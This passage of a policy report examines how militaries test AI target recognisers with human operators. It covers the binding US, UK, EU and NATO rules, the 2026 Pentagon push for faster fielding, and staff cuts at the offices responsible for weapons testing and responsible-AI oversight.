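The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three thousand correct decisions by one crew in the desert are no evidence of performance in snow and little evidence of how another crew would perform. To guard against very rare mishaps, a programme therefore has to rely mainly on design, such as the turret that needs a fresh approval, and on limits to where the system may operate. Joint trials are better suited to finding out whether operators miss 5 per cent of errors or 50 per cent.

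### Which rules are binding

The most detailed binding rules are American. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, in which military users try a system under realistic conditions. The department's two guidebooks, on AI-enabled systems (February 2025) and autonomous systems (September 2025), cover developmental testing, which happens while engineers are still designing the system. Britain has JSP 936. The European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI in May 2025, and NATO adopted principles for responsible use in 2021 and revised its AI strategy in 2024.

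| Document | Status | What it asks for concerning operators |
|---|---|---|
| US Manual 5000.101 | Binding on Pentagon acquisition programmes within its scope | An evaluation of human-machine integration and a strategy for evaluating teaming |
| US guidebook on AI-enabled systems | Advice | Early tests of HSI, calibrated trust and teaming |
| US guidebook on autonomous systems | Advice | Methods for systems that remove or greatly reduce the operator's role |
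| UK JSP 936, Part 1 | Binding within the Ministry of Defence | Appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs by the people concerned |
| European Defence Agency white paper | Advice | Attention to human factors in trustworthy AI |
| NATO principles and strategy | Political commitments that each member applies itself | Appropriate human-machine interaction and a way to disengage the system |

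The American manual requires test agencies to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's behaviour, including when the system leaves the conditions in which it should perform well. Agencies must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended results. These evaluations come close to testing operators' mental models and boundary awareness. The independent test data must include examples unlike the training data, and developers must not see them beforehand, which makes it harder to tune a recogniser to the test.

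The manual is weaker on trust, because it requires testers to evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system" rather than whether the user's trust is calibrated. It also does not set a minimum catch rate or a number of operators, so two programmes could both comply after very different trials.

It also leaves out the systems that are changing fastest. The Department of Defense wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excluded reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore cover a desert-trained recogniser but not a chatbot like the one in the Chinese ship incident.

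The manual probably remains in force. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists no successor to the manual's parent instruction up to April 2026, although this does not settle the status of the manual itself. The log also lists the February 2025 guidebook, but programmes are not required to follow guidebooks.

As is usual for a British joint service publication, the first part of JSP 936 is mandatory for staff. Its principle of understanding requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers include ways to achieve this. The principle states an aim, so a programme still has to decide how much understanding an operator needs and how to test for it. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by the Ministry of Defence's senior officers for responsible AI, describes the ministry as still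 preparing the organisational changes behind this approach.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about over-reliance than these defence documents. It requires designers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias. But the act exempts systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the duty would apply to a system that screens job applicants and not to one that selects targets.

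NATO's 2024 strategy calls for a network of facilities across the alliance to test and evaluate AI. This could help smaller members that cannot afford their own trials, though a recogniser that passed with one country's crews might need another trial with crews who were trained differently. A common method would at least make the results comparable. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Proposed Standard*, which a working group has been developing since October 2024, is meant to provide one. It covers the joint performance of people and AI, and deliberately leaves verification of the AI by itself to others.

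### The case for faster fielding

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for speed in a January 2026 strategy for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He describes military AI as a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In his view, commercial models improve so quickly that forces should not be using ones that are months or years old. He therefore directs the CDAO to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. He also wants small teams to give operators AI, collect their feedback within days and update the AI faster than an enemy can adapt.

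This argument is serious because operators may have to work with an old model that makes four times as many errors while testers spend a year on a new one. People in the field also meet situations that no tester thought of, and an enemy may attack before a trial has finished. But Hegseth does not estimate either risk, so the memorandum does not show for which systems speed is worth the danger.

Quick feedback from operators is also a poor way to find the errors that matter most here. Analysts can report a wrong label the same day they notice it, but they won't notice it if they approve the label without opening the video. Developers who relied on such feedback would fix the errors operators already catch and leave the others in place.

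Hegseth also wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions. Like a count of accepted labels, usage rises whether operators accept correct outputs or wrong ones. A measure of mission impact could correct for this if it included mishaps and near misses.

The Department of War lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, and lets a monthly board waive requirements that do not come from statute. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth calls such barriers, including those in testing, "operational risks". Congress requires operational testing of major weapons by law, so the board cannot waive it. But the manual's detailed duties concerning operators are largely the department's own policy, and the board could probably waive them.

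A short joint trial need not conflict with the 30-day goal. The trial sketched above would take each operator ten hours, so a unit with simulators and recordings ready could finish it in two weeks. It could reveal, for example, that experienced operators miss most of a new version's errors at dusk, though it would not support a claim of one mishap in a million. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that responsible AI should mean the same as AI that works in operations. The Pentagon made a similar case in its 2022 plan, arguing that well-founded trust would speed adoption by overcoming hesitation.

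### Who is left to do the testing

Simulators and recordings are of little use without people to run the trials and check the results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees weapons testing and had earlier warned that Patriot crews needed more expertise. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, gives the number of authorised civilian posts in the office before and after the cuts.

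| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Posts in the four warfare areas | 62 | 17 | 28 |
| Of these, land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

The office also cut its oversight list from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Even so, the number of programmes per post in the warfare areas rose from about four to about six. The figures exclude military staff, so they do not show the whole workload.

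The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They thought this increased the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Joint trials are especially vulnerable to this risk, because a reviewer has to know enough about both learned models and human behaviour to notice that a crew was unusually good or that the trial contained no errors for the crew to catch. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

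The Pentagon defends the cuts as saving money, and GAO accepts that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. Nobody has yet shown that the cuts caused a particular weapon to reach the field with a flaw. That evidence may be slow to appear, especially in public. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the department has stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports. Congress had asked the testing office to report on how the reorganisation affected its testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026).

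Some programmes may escape the office's scrutiny altogether. Scanlon notes that the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for fielding equipment, falls outside the office's formal mandate. Officers told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. Manual 5000.101 applies to every acquisition route, but programmes can easily neglect its requirements if nobody checks that they are met.

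The CDAO, which is supposed to help programmes apply the Pentagon's AI principles, is also short of people. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 uses of AI across the department. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, Military Times reports. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still incomplete. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. A council where parts of the department shared solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem.

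GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. This may be a good sign, since a team that reports no risks may not have looked for any. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six responsible-AI tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, and that some of the projects were at an early stage.

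Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Without monitoring, a unit could install an update that doubled the number of errors its operators miss and learn of the increase only from a mishap.
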